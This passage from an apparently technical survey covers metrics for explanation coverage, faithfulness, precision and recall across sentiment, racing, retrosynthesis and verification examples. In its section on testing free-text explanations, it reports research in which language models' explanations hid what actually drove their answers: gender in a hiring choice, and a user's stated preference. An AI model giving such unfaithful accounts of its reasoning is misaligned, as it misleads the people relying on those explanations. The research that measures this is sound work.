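- **Sharpness** is, roughly, the probability that the score of a word picked at random from the whole dataset falls outside the range.

In one sentence, the word "memorable" had a score of 0.479. The natural generalisation is that words more positive than "memorable" score between 0.479 and 1. This rule covered 1.6% of words and had a sharpness of 99.8%, because hardly any words score that high. Its validity was only 3.1%, so it was almost always wrong. Widening the range to between −0.01 and 1 raised validity to 90.4% but lowered sharpness to 28.6%. The wider rule was usually right because most words of any kind fall in that range.

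In the extreme case, a rule that applies to every word and allows any score from −1 to 1 has 100% coverage and 100% validity but zero sharpness. An evaluator who looked only at coverage and validity would consider it perfect.

Zhou and colleagues then built a set of nine rules from 300 sentences, aiming for a validity of 90%, and tested it on 1,910 others. The rules covered every word, with a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%. Since a random word's score would fall in the predicted range about 74% of the time, the rules improved on chance by only about 15 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues call this a crude understanding of the model.

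The individual rules differed greatly:

| Rule | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness | Validity expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative adjectives | 3.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% | 16.5% |
| Common words such as "the" | 47.5% | 90.8% | 23.5% | 76.5% |
| Words with no sentiment | 17.1% | 90.0% | 15.6% | 84.4% |

The last rule is effectively the catch-all that brought coverage to 100%, and it beats chance by less than six points. The rule for negative adjectives describes something specific about the model but adds only three points of coverage, so the researchers would have had no reason to write it if they had been rewarded for coverage alone.

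Coverage in this study is a share of words rather than of decisions, but an evaluator can apply sharpness to explanations of whole decisions. For each explanation, she can check how many alerts with a different label it would also describe correctly. The sentence about patterns in the images describes all such alerts, while "A sharp streak with nothing at the same place in the reference image" describes very few alerts labelled as variable stars. She can set a limit on this number in advance and count only the explanations below it.

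### Overlapping rules

Several rules can cover the same decision, so adding their coverages can count it more than once. Suppose three rules describe the 940 alerts labelled as artefacts. The source is elongated in 396 of them, the reference image is empty in 380, and the difference image shows a black-and-white pair of blobs in 250. These numbers add up to 1,026, or 109% of the artefacts, because the source is also elongated in 300 of the alerts with an empty reference image and in ten of those with a pair of blobs.

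A coverage count should include each alert only once. The two largest rules, elongation and an empty reference image, cover 396 + 80 = 476 alerts, or 51%. Elongation and blob pairs cover more, 396 + 240 = 636 alerts, or 68%, even though the pair rule is the smallest of the three. If no alert has both an empty reference image and a pair of blobs, all three rules cover 716 alerts, or 76%.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of count to find out how many explanations a person would have to read. It studies image classifiers, and each explanation is a minimal set of concepts. One kind lists concepts that are enough to preserve the label when all others are erased from the model's internal representation of the image. For some images of ships, "harbour" alone was enough. The other kind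 lists concepts whose erasure changes the label.

A single image can have hundreds of these explanations. The researchers therefore define Maximum Coverage@K as the largest number of images that any K explanations can cover together:

MaxCov@K = max |B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ B_K|,

where each B is the set of images to which one explanation applies. Dividing by the number of images gives a share between 0 and 1.

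Finding the best K explanations is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Canizales and colleagues use a greedy method, which takes the explanation that covers the most images, then the one that adds the most new images, and so on. In the alerts example, it would pick elongation and then the blob pairs. The greedy method always covers at least 63% as many images as the best K explanations, so its count may understate the best possible coverage but can't exceed it.

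The researchers grouped images by what the model did with them, such as correctly labelling cars or mistaking lakes for pastures. In each of the four groups in the main results, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one of the methods for erasing concepts. Most of the other explanations applied to only a few images each.

They also tested whether these explanations were specific to their groups by mixing several groups together. The share of images that each explanation covered dropped considerably. An explanation that fit any group would have kept its coverage, so the drop is good evidence that these explanations were specific, but not that they were sensible. For one model, the explanations with the highest coverage for satellite images of annual crops included the concepts "fairy" and "coal".

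The 100% is a share of only those images whose label changed when the researchers erased every concept on the list, whichever erasure method they used. They excluded all other images. In a preliminary check on one model with 150 concepts, each method changed the label of at least 75% of the images, so as many as a quarter could be missing, or more if the methods failed on different images. Full coverage therefore means that a few explanations cover all the images that the full list of concepts could explain.

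The count also includes some explanations that don't fully meet the definition of an explanation. If a set of concepts is enough to preserve a label, restoring another concept should not change the label. The researchers assumed this to save time, then tested it by restoring up to ten random concepts. The label stayed the same in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the group.

### COMET and the choice of variations

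A coverage figure also depends on where the inputs come from. *COMET* (Chaudhary, Renda and colleagues, 2024) explains models that predict how many clock cycles a processor needs to run a basic block, which is a short piece of machine code. Compilers can use such predictions to choose between versions of a program. An explanation names a few features of the block, which may be particular instructions, the number of instructions, or a dependency that makes one instruction wait for another.

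COMET tests a set of features by keeping them and randomly changing the rest of the block. Precision is the share of these variations for which the prediction stays within half a cycle of the original. Coverage is the share of variations that still contain the features when COMET can change any part of the block. COMET looks for the set with the largest coverage among those with precision above 0.7.

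COMET's explanations of a neural network called Ithemal had an average precision of about 0.8 and an average coverage of 0.19 across 200 blocks. The researchers generated 10,000 variations of each block, and on average about 1,900 of them contained the features named in the explanation. Because each set of variations was generated artificially from a single block, a coverage of 0.19 does not mean that COMET explained 19% of Ithemal's predictions or that each explanation applies to 19% of real programs.

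The average coverage of 0.19 also depends on how often COMET keeps a feature unchanged, which it does with a probability of roughly 0.5. If it kept each feature independently of the others, coverage would be 0.5 for explanations with one feature, 0.25 for two and 0.125 for three. An average of 0.19 is about what one would expect from explanations with two or three features, whatever those features are.

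Chaudhary and colleagues write that the variations should ideally come from a uniform distribution, in which every possible variation is equally likely. They could not sample that way, but they estimated how many variations exist. One block of seven instructions has about 1.94 × 10³⁸, of which about 6.58 × 10²⁹ keep the first instruction. Under a uniform distribution, an explanation that named only this instruction would have a coverage of

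6.58 × 10²⁹ / 1.94 × 10³⁸ ≈ 0.000000003.

With COMET's sampling, its coverage would be about 0.5. Both numbers are correct, but readers cannot interpret either one without knowing the sampling distribution.

The same problem affects Anchors when it explains text. Lopardo and colleagues describe a restaurant review for which the rule required the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine" to all appear, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. To estimate precision, the software replaces each of the other words with a meaningless placeholder half of the time. If it measured coverage on variations where the rule's words were also replaced half of the time, any four-word rule would score 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06, however common its words were. In a collection of real reviews, coverage would depend on how often people use those words together.

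Coverage also failed to distinguish between two quite different models. The average for uiCA, a hand-built processor simulator, was 0.18, almost the same as for Ithemal. An engineer would learn more from how the explanations differed. Those for Ithemal more often named just the number of instructions, while those for uiCA more often named particular instructions and dependencies. For example, one block with a slow division instruction took 39 cycles. Ithemal predicted 23, and its explanation was the number of instructions. uiCA predicted 36, and its explanation included the division.

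Chaudhary and colleagues also tested COMET on a simple model they wrote, for which the correct explanations are known. The model assigns a cost to each instruction, to each dependency and to the number of instructions, and predicts the largest of these costs. The correct explanation is the feature or features with the largest cost. COMET's explanation counted as accurate if it named at least one such feature and nothing else.

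| Method | Processor type Haswell | Processor type Skylake |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| Always name the most common type of feature | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| Choose features at random | 26.6% | 26.6% |

This is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than a coverage figure, because the researchers knew what had produced each prediction. But the conditions favoured COMET. The simple model used exactly the features that COMET can name, whereas a neural network may combine them in ways that COMET cannot express. The researchers had also chosen several of COMET's settings to maximise accuracy on this model, using blocks from the same dataset. And when several features tied for the largest cost, an explanation that named only one of them still counted as correct.

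### What to disclose

Anyone who publishes a coverage figure should specify the denominator, the weights, the sampling distribution and what counted as an explanation. In the alerts example, changing any one of these would change the result:

| Choice | In the example | If the evaluator chose differently |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | All 1,000 alerts | If the program crashed on 40 of the 50 unexplained alerts and the evaluator left those out, plain coverage would be 950 / 960 = 99%. |
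| Weights | 1, 5 and 100 | With weights of 1, 5 and 20, weighted coverage would be 1,056 / 1,390 = 76%. |
| Sampling distribution | One night's alerts, in their natural proportions | In a test set with equal numbers of each label, plain coverage would be about 51%. |
| What counted as an explanation | Any text the program returned | If 600 of the artefact explanations read "This does not look like a real source" and the evaluator rejected them as too general, plain coverage would be 350 / 1,000 = 35%. |

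## Measuring how many of the reasons behind a decision are stated

Decision coverage counts an alert as explained even when the explanation gives one reason out of five. Reason coverage is the share of the relevant facts behind one decision that its explanation states. To calculate it, the evaluator needs a list of those facts, written before she reads the explanation. Statisticians call this share recall, and they pair it with precision, the share of the explanation's claims that the record supports:

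recall = listed facts that the explanation states correctly / all listed facts

precision = supported claims / all claims in the explanation

Suppose the classifier labels a streak an artefact, and the list has five facts. The source is elongated, its edges are sharper than a star's, the reference image is empty at that position, a second exposure does not show the source, and no known asteroid was there. Three explanations might score as follows:

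| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The source is elongated." | 1/1 = 100% | 1/5 = 20% | 33% |
| Four of the facts and one false claim | 4/5 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% | 80% |
| All five facts and five false claims | 5/10 = 50% | 5/5 = 100% | 67% |

The first explanation has perfect precision because it takes no risks. The harmonic mean, usually called F1, combines the two scores:

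F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. An ordinary average would give the first explanation 60%, although it leaves out four of the five facts. F1 also counts every fact equally, so if elongation matters more than the asteroid check, the evaluator should weight the facts, as she did the decisions.

### Formula 1 and weather

A complete list of the reasons behind a decision is hard to get. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1 racing because detailed timing data are public and fixed rules can turn the data into facts. For a driver's tyre strategy, the list contains the number of pit stops, the laps on which they happened, the tyre changes and the finishing position. Other decisions concern the undercut, in which a driver stops before a rival to gain time on fresh tyres, and the overcut, in which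 the driver stays out longer. For these, the list contains both drivers' pit laps, the type of move, whether it worked and the time gained. The full dataset has 7,253 decisions from 157 races, and the comparison of models uses a sample of 207.

Each language model received the data for a decision and explained the decision in English, Spanish or Portuguese. Another language model split the explanation into claims of fixed types, such as a pit lap or a finishing position. A program compared each claim with the data and marked it as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. In one explanation of an overcut, the program found support for six of eight claims, but the model had written that the move failed when the data showed it worked.

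These are the results for the six models that had no extra training for the task:

| Model | English: precision | Recall | F1 | Portuguese: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
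| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |

In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but stated only 46% of the listed facts and ranked last by F1. Claude ranked first by F1 despite having the lowest precision, so choosing by precision alone would have led to the wrong model. The margins are small, though. Grok's precision was only 0.001 higher than gpt-5.5's, which ranked second by F1, and the five models below Claude all had F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.65.

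In English, grok ranked first with a recall of 0.84. It made about nine claims per explanation, compared with about four in Portuguese. But a safety filter on the hosting service blocked 71 of the English inputs for grok and DeepSeek. Santillana left these out of the two models' scores, so the English scores don't all cover the same decisions.

Small models that Santillana trained on example explanations did much better, with an F1 of about 0.98 in English. One with a billion parameters made 5.6 claims per explanation and covered 97% of the facts, while Claude made 8.2 and covered 73%. The training examples came from templates that state the listed facts, so the small models had in effect learned what was on the list. Santillana warns that they may do worse on explanations that don't follow the templates.

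The other models may have left facts out because they had not been asked for all of them. To test this, Santillana tried a prompt that asked five of the models, in English, to state every fact the data supported. Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Most of the fall came from grok, whose recall dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. The mean for the other four fell from 0.55 to 0.52, with two models improving and two getting worse. This prompt did not solve the problem, but the result is only weak evidence that asking for completeness generally makes explanations less complete.

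Measurement errors can also cause part of such a drop. Santillana found that when a service limited the rate of requests, failed attempts to extract claims could count as zero, which had reversed a ranking until the explanations were rescored. Grok's precision stayed at 0.88 while its recall fell sharply, which could mean either that it wrote much less or that the extraction missed much of what it wrote. An evaluator who sees this pattern should read some of the explanations before attributing the drop to the model.

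The weather experiment used 150 records per language from public forecasts by the US agency NOAA, each listing the temperature, wind, chance of rain and state of the sky. Grok was the most precise of five models in all three languages but never had the highest F1. In English, its precision was 0.95 and its recall was 0.51, while DeepSeek had the lowest precision, 0.86, and a recall of 0.85.

Santillana had a second language model, from a different company, extract the claims again, and the ranking of the systems stayed the same. On 120 explanations, the scores correlated at 0.55 with the ratings of a language model acting as judge. These checks suggest that the ranking does not depend on which model extracts the claims. Santillana did not compare the scores with human judgements, so the checks do not show that a racing engineer would consider the high-scoring explanations complete.

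The extraction also misses any claim that does not fit one of the fixed types. One model named a driver's protected teammate as Verstappen and described the effect on the championship. Neither detail was in the data it had received, but its precision was still perfect.

### Facts that can be checked and facts that mattered

The lists that Santillana calls complete are complete only for facts that the rules can derive from the timing data. If a team called its driver in because he complained about his tyres over the radio, no list would contain that reason. The lists also include facts that cannot have influenced the decision, such as the finishing position and the time gained, which nobody knew when the driver turned into the pit lane. These facts still belong in a good account of the race.

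Also, racing teams made the decisions, and the language models only explained them. Recall in this study therefore measures how informative an explanation is, and even a score of 100% would not mean that the explanation was faithful to any model's decision.

For the telescope classifier that uses only distance from the detector's edge, an explanation of a streak near the edge could state all five facts in the earlier list and nothing false. Its precision and recall would both be 100%, but it would omit the streak's distance from the edge, the only fact that produced the label.

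Khan could tell that a program had left out a constraint because the satellite planner records every constraint, but with a learned model the evaluator has to find the causes by experiment. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) defines two properties of an explanation. It is complete if it cites everything that has a causal effect on the model's answer, and sound if everything it cites has such an effect. These are recall and precision, measured against a list of causes instead of a list of facts.

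### Removing the stated reasons, or keeping only those

In one such experiment, the evaluator removes a stated reason from the input, as with the painted-out streak. If the reason mattered, the decision should change, or the model should at least become less confident. The evaluator can also remove everything except the stated reasons. If the explanation gave all the reasons the model needed, the decision should stay the same.

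DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of tests for models that classify text, turned these two checks into scores. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its own label for input x, and let R be the part of the input that the explanation cites. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone).

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that removing the cited evidence lowered the model's confidence in its prediction. A low sufficiency score is also good, despite the name, because it means the cited evidence was enough on its own to preserve the prediction. A negative comprehensiveness score means the model was more confident without the cited evidence.

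Suppose a version of the telescope classifier reads a table of features instead of images. It gives a streak a 95% probability of being an artefact, and this falls to 30% when the features it relies on are missing. The explanation cites only elongation. The scores depend on what the classifier really uses:

| What the classifier uses | Without elongation | Comprehensiveness | With elongation alone | Sufficiency |
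|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elongation only | 30% | 0.65 | 95% | 0 |
| Elongation and an empty reference image, both necessary | 30% | 0.65 | 30% | 0.65 |
| Elongation or an empty reference image, either one enough | 95% | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Distance from the edge only | 95% | 0 | 30% | 0.65 |

The explanation is complete only in the first row. An evaluator who calculated only comprehensiveness would miss the omission in the second row, and one who calculated only sufficiency would miss the omission in the third.

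Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice between such scores must be justified by what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. "Without the elongation, the label would have been different" is a claim about comprehensiveness, while "The elongation was enough" is a claim about sufficiency. The purpose also determines how much an explanation may leave out. US lenders have to tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision, so leaving out a minor one may be acceptable.

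DeYoung and colleagues used the scores to compare several ways of ranking the words in a text by importance. They removed or kept between 1% and 50% of the words and averaged the results. For film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19 and a sufficiency of 0.09, compared with 0.06 and 0.33 for words in random order. Attention weights, the numbers inside the model that control how much it draws on each word, had a lower comprehensiveness of 0.13 but matched the passages that people had marked as evidence better than LIME did.

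Agreement with people therefore cannot replace these tests. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) supports this by showing that evidence people mark as relevant may score poorly on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

### Unnatural inputs

Both scores assume that the model reacts to the missing evidence, but it may instead react to how unusual the altered input is. If the evaluator covers a streak with a black rectangle, the classifier receives an image with a sharp-edged hole, which no telescope produces and which may itself look like an artefact. The label would then stay the same even if the streak had caused it. With text, by contrast, removing words often lowers the model's confidence because the remaining words no longer make a sentence, so any explanation appears to have named something important.

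Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much an explanation's score depends on whether the uncited words are deleted or replaced. In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 78% probability of being positive, and the explanation cites "gorgeous" and "seductive". With no text at all, the probability is 50%. With only the two cited words, it is 72%, so they preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) ≈ 79% of the signal. If the other words are replaced with words from other reviews, the probability is 61% and the cited words preserve only 39%.

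To interpret such numbers, Basu and Chakraborty compare the cited words with 50 random sets of the same size. In the example, the cited words beat 92% of the random sets when the other words are deleted and 68% when they are replaced. The difference was much larger for one model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Its cited words beat random ones 86% of the time with deletion and 43% with replacement, so the explanation looks faithful under deletion but worse than chance under replacement. On long film reviews, however, replacement usually gave the higher score.

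Basu and Chakraborty also applied a test like the one from DeYoung and colleagues to 120 combinations of model, task and score, this time removing steps from written reasoning. Its verdicts on comprehensiveness disagreed with those of their own test in 44% of cases, and in nearly all of these the older test was more favourable. Removing random text had often done as much damage as removing the cited text. The 44% figure depends on the thresholds they chose for a positive verdict, but a raw score is clearly hard to interpret without comparing it with the effect of removing random text.

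*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes several attempts by other researchers to make the altered inputs less strange to the model. ROAR retrains the model after removing the features. The developers of a later method, ROAD, found that the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer, as a long, thin hole in a telescope image would reveal that there had been a streak. They fill the hole with estimated values instead of retraining. F-Fidelity adapts the model to altered inputs by training it a little more, but Basu and Chakraborty object that the result then describes the adapted model rather than the one people are using.

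An evaluator of the telescope classifier could replace the streak with sky from elsewhere in the same image and, as a control, do the same to equally large patches that the explanation does not mention. If the label changes only when the streak is replaced, the streak probably mattered. If two ways of replacing it give different results, she should report both.

### Testing free-text explanations

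Unlike a feature list, a paragraph of free text does not point to parts of the input that a program can delete, as Sun notes, so someone first has to work out which facts it cites. *ReSS* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables and write out their reasoning. It sets between one and four of the cited features to "unknown" and measures how far accuracy falls, then does the same with features that the reasoning did not mention.

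To test an explanation, the evaluator should count how many of the model's own decisions change. Accuracy is a less suitable measure because it rises if removing a cited feature turns a wrong label into a right one, even though the feature clearly mattered. The same problem affects *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which tests models that first score an image for named concepts and then predict a label from those scores. In one test, keeping only the five most important concepts restored the model's full accuracy of 76.46%, but equal accuracy does not guarantee the same label for every image.

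Another approach is to add or change something in the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. Luo and colleagues describe an example from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), in which GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders but kept their ages and skills the same, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations often cited skills and age, but none cited gender. They could have scored well against a list of the candidates' qualifications even though they omitted a fact that changed the answer.

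Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with multiple-choice questions, adding a remark that the user liked one of the options. When the remark changed a model's answer, they checked whether the explanation acknowledged it. After adjusting for answers that would have changed by chance, they scored one model 0.225 out of 1 and another 0.12. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion lowered the scores to 0.02 and 0.

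The researchers propose changing the decision instead of the explanation. A second language model deletes every fact that the explanation did not cite, and the first model answers again. An uncited fact can no longer influence the answer if the second model identifies the facts correctly and the new explanation cites the same ones as the old. This could suit a hiring decision, where gender should not count, but for a telescope alert it could delete evidence that the classifier was right to use.

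A test with an added remark shows only whether the explanation mentions that remark. It cannot find a cause the evaluator has not thought of, such as distance from the detector's edge.

### Averaging per case or per fact

To summarise reason coverage over many decisions, the evaluator can average in two ways. Suppose one alert has two relevant facts and the explanation states both, while another has ten and the explanation states three. The average per case is (100% + 30%) / 2 = 65%. The average per fact is (2 + 3) / (2 + 10) ≈ 42%. In general, if decision i has nᵢ relevant facts and its explanation states kᵢ of them, then for N decisions

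coverage per case = (1/N) Σ (kᵢ / nᵢ)

coverage per fact = Σ kᵢ / Σ nᵢ.

An astronomer can use the first figure to judge how complete a typical explanation is. The second is the share of all the reasons that the explanations state, and it depends mostly on complicated decisions because they have the most reasons behind them.

In *TEMPLAR*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report both figures for radiology templates, which are forms with a slot for each kind of finding. They treat the clinical concepts in a radiologist's report as the facts, and count a concept as covered if the template has a slot for it. The arithmetic is the same as for explanations, but the figures measure how much a template could record rather than how much of a model's reasoning an explanation states.

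On 49 reports of whole-body scans, templates from an earlier method called ASTAR covered 80.7% of concepts per case and 86.7% per concept. The per-concept figure is higher because the templates did better on reports with many concepts. On 200 abdominal scans, most of the templates written by general-purpose language models had slightly higher coverage per case than per concept.

The choice of average can also change a ranking. On the whole-body scans, two language models wrote templates with these results:

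| Model that wrote the template | Coverage per case | Coverage per concept |
|---|---|---|
| qwen3.6-flash | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 76.3% | 80.8% |

Qwen is ahead per case and DeepSeek per concept, but with 49 reports, the differences of 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also extracted the concepts and matched them to the slots, so it helped score its own template.

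Higher coverage did not always make the templates more useful. Hu and colleagues applied templates from one hospital dataset to another. A new way of grouping concepts raised coverage per case from 55% to 85%, but reports rebuilt from the completed templates resembled the originals less. A template can have a slot for a finding and still record it wrongly or too vaguely.

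## Measuring the accuracy of template explanations

Template accuracy is the share of filled-in templates that are right, such as "Labelled *artefact* because the source in the *new image* is *elongated*". A sentence of this kind is right only if it passes three checks. Suppose an evaluator applies them in order to 1,000 explanations:

| Check | Example of a failure | Pass rate among those that passed the previous check | Explanations left |
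|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the right template? | The sentence is about elongation, but the alert shows a pair of blobs. | 95% | 950 |
| Are the slots filled correctly? | The sentence names the reference image, but the streak is in the new one. | 90% | 855 |
| Is the sentence true of the model? | The classifier used distance from the detector's edge, not elongation. | 90% | about 770 |

Only 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 77% of the explanations are fully right, although each rate looks good by itself.

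These rates are conditional on the previous check. If the evaluator instead ran each check on all 1,000 explanations and got the same three rates, the share that is fully right could range from 75%, if no explanation failed more than one check, to 90%, if the failures overlapped as much as possible. She should therefore run all three checks on the same explanations and report how many pass every one.

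The first two checks require only the images and the label, while the third requires experiments on the classifier, such as painting out the streak. The explanations of the 95 artefacts near the detector's edge, for example, could all pass the first two checks and fail the third. Published figures often cover only one of the three, usually the choice of template or the filling of slots. A reader who sees "90% accurate" may wrongly assume that nine out of ten sentences are entirely right.

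### Templates for chemical reactions

Large-scale figures on the choice of template come from chemistry. Many retrosynthesis programs propose reactants, or ingredients, by applying reaction templates, which are rules for changing particular bonds. One template applies to a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to nitrogen. It splits the carbon from the nitrogen and completes the two pieces as a carboxylic acid and an amine. For paracetamol, this gives acetic acid and 4-aminophenol. A chemist can read the rule and judge whether the reaction would work.

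Software extracts templates from recorded reactions by finding the atoms whose bonds changed and keeping some of their surroundings. *TempRe* (2025) contrasts programs that select a template with template-free programs, which write out the reactants directly. Template-free programs can propose new kinds of reaction, but they often produce implausible or malformed molecules. Template-based programs are easier to interpret but perform poorly on rare and unfamiliar reactions. According to *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (2026), the performance of template-based programs depends strongly on the quality and coverage of the extracted templates, and their chosen level of specificity can also limit it.

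### What a template library covers

A program cannot choose the right template if its library does not contain it. Williams, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Chemistry by Design (CbyD)*, measured how often this happens. Their dataset, released in November 2026, contains 56,640 reactions from 3,502 published syntheses of natural products and drugs. They extracted templates from two collections of patent reactions, USPTO-Full and Pistachio, which had about 970,000 and 4.3 million reactions after cleaning. They applied these templates to the product of each reaction in their dataset. A reaction counts as covered if at least one template reproduces the reactants the chemists reported.

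By this definition, the templates covered 56.1% of the reactions. Patents tend to describe reliable, well-established reactions, while academic chemists who synthesise natural products often try to do something new. About 32% of the reactions in the dataset change the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms around a bond or a carbon centre, compared with 5% to 6% in the patent collections.

A program limited to these templates could therefore match the reported reactants in at most 56% of cases. Its actual score would be lower, because a reaction counts as covered even if the program would never pick the one template that works.

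Coverage also depends on how specific the templates are. Williams and colleagues used the extraction software's default setting, which keeps the atoms next to the changed ones and certain nearby groups. Templates that kept less of this context would fit more molecules and probably raise coverage, but they would also fit many molecules on which the reaction would fail. At the extreme, a template that allowed any bond to break would be another catch-all explanation.

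*Reaction precedents extend retrosynthetic prediction beyond training coverage* (2026) tested the model RetroStepLM on reactions whose templates had been withheld from it. On a test set for 2025, the model ranked the right answer first in 1% to 8% of cases when it could look up examples in a restricted collection of reactions, and in 11% to 34% when it could use the full collection. The gain was smallest for the rarest templates, averaging about 8 percentage points for those with at most 100 recorded examples and about 28 points for those with more than 10,000.

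### The right reactants from a different template

The library may contain more than one suitable template. *ConRetroBert* (Basher, Garibay and colleagues, May 2026) shows how much this affects the scores. The program converts the product and each template in its library into a list of 256 numbers, then ranks the templates by how well their numbers match the product's. It applies the top 50 templates, removes duplicate results, and ranks each set of reactants by the highest-ranked template that produced it.

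The test set has about 5,000 reactions from US patents, each with one recorded set of reactants and the template extracted from it. The table compares four versions of the program:

| Version | Recorded template ranked first | Recorded reactants ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| First training stage only | 21.4% | 50.5% |
| Second stage, with the templates' numbers fixed | 38.3% | 61.3% |
| Second stage, with the templates' numbers adjusted | 37.3% | 62.4% |
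| Fixed numbers, after earlier training on a much larger patent collection | 74.2% | 75.4% |

The third version finds the recorded reactants 62% of the time, but an evaluator who required the recorded template would conclude that it succeeds 37% of the time. In one run, this version put the correct reactants first in 3,129 cases. The recorded template produced them in 1,790 of these cases, and a different template produced them in the other 1,339 (43%).

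One possible reason is that two templates can describe the same change to the same bonds but keep different amounts of the surrounding structure. Basher and colleagues have not yet classified how the successful alternatives relate to the recorded templates. They attribute part of the gap to the many templates that don't fit the molecule and so produce nothing. When the first-ranked template fails in this way, the next one that works takes its place. In the third version, the first-ranked template itself produced the recorded reactants in only 42% of cases. Most of the other 20 percentage points must have come from templates further down the list.

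Scoring programs on whether they match the recorded template can also lead an evaluator to prefer the wrong one. The second version scores higher than the third on templates but lower on reactants. The evaluator cannot fix this by applying the same correction to every version, because the gap between the template and reactant scores is about 25 points for the third version and only one point for the fourth.

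The recorded templates also contain errors. Of the 5,005 in the test set, 36 require more than one product molecule, so the program cannot use them. Another 79 do not reproduce the reactants from which the software extracted them. A program that picked one of these 79 would be marked correct on the template but not on the reactants. Excluding the faulty records raises the third version's accuracy on reactants from 62.5% to 63.4%.

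Scores for template choice also vary greatly with how common the template is. In a separate test, a simpler model that also ranks templates by similarity ranked the recorded template first in 54% of cases when it had more than five training examples, 19% when it had one to five, and 9% when it had none. An average over all reactions would hide the weakness on rare templates, just as plain coverage hid the missing explanations for supernovae.

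Matching reactants is a fairer test than matching templates, but it still understates success, because a chemist can often make the same molecule from other reactants, as the chemists' questionnaire suggested.

### Explaining the model or describing its answer

A template-based program such as ConRetroBert obtains the reactants by applying a template to the product, so the statement that the reactants came from that template is true of the model.

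A template-free program has no such step. Other software can still extract a template by comparing the program's answer with the product, and if the extraction works, the template should fit the answer it came from. That template describes the proposed reaction but had no part in producing the answer. A chemist could receive identical templates from the two programs and be unable to tell from the text that only one was faithful.

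Even in a template-based program, the template explains only the last step. ConRetroBert selects a template because two lists of numbers are similar, and the template does not show which features of the molecule made them similar. A chemist might assume that the program ranked another reaction lower because a sensitive group elsewhere in the molecule would have interfered. She could test this by replacing the group and checking whether the ranking changes.

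The explanation should also show the template that produced the reactants, which is often not the one ranked first. If several templates produce the same reactants, removing the one shown may not change the answer, as with the telescope classifier, for which either of two features was enough.

### Rebuilding a certificate from its explanation

Slots are easier to check when a decision comes with a complete record of its grounds. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) work with such records at J.P. Morgan in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*. Formal verification uses mathematical methods to establish whether a process can ever behave in a certain way, such as settling a trade without checking for sanctions. The result comes with a certificate that a computer can check. The certificate may list a path through the process, a path that ends in a loop, or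 a set of states that the process can never leave. Compliance officers have to act on these certificates but often cannot read them.

The researchers trained two small neural networks. The first turns a certificate into text, copying the names of states directly from the certificate. The second is trained to rebuild the certificate from that text alone. A program then compares the original and rebuilt certificates, so nobody has to mark the explanations by hand. The training data consisted of 5,841 certificates with explanations from 48 templates, so the first network learned to produce text much like that of the templates.

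The comparison treats each certificate as a set of facts, most of which pair a state with its role, such as being the second state on a path. If F(C) is the set of facts in the original certificate and F(C′) the set in the rebuilt one, then

soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|

coverage = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|.

The two scores are the precision and recall of the rebuilt certificate. In one example, a path runs from KYCVerification, a check of the customer's identity, through SanctionsScreening and CollateralCheck to SettlementFinal. The certificate contains five facts, one for each position on the path and one for the target. The second network rebuilt all five from the text, so precision and recall were both 5/5.

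The main result is the share of explanations whose rebuilt certificate contains no wrong facts, which is a stricter measure than average soundness. The test set had 420 certificates, 35 in each of 12 categories, with one category for each combination of six kinds of certificate and a "yes" or "no" verdict.

| Method | Sound explanations | Soundness rate | Mean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single setting | 259 of 420 | 61.7% | 0.94 |
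| Best single setting for each category | 330 of 420 | 78.6% | not given |
| Choosing among 37 settings | 378 of 420 | 90.0% | not given |
| Templates held out of training | averaged over four tests | 82.4% | 0.91 |

### Every true fact and a false one

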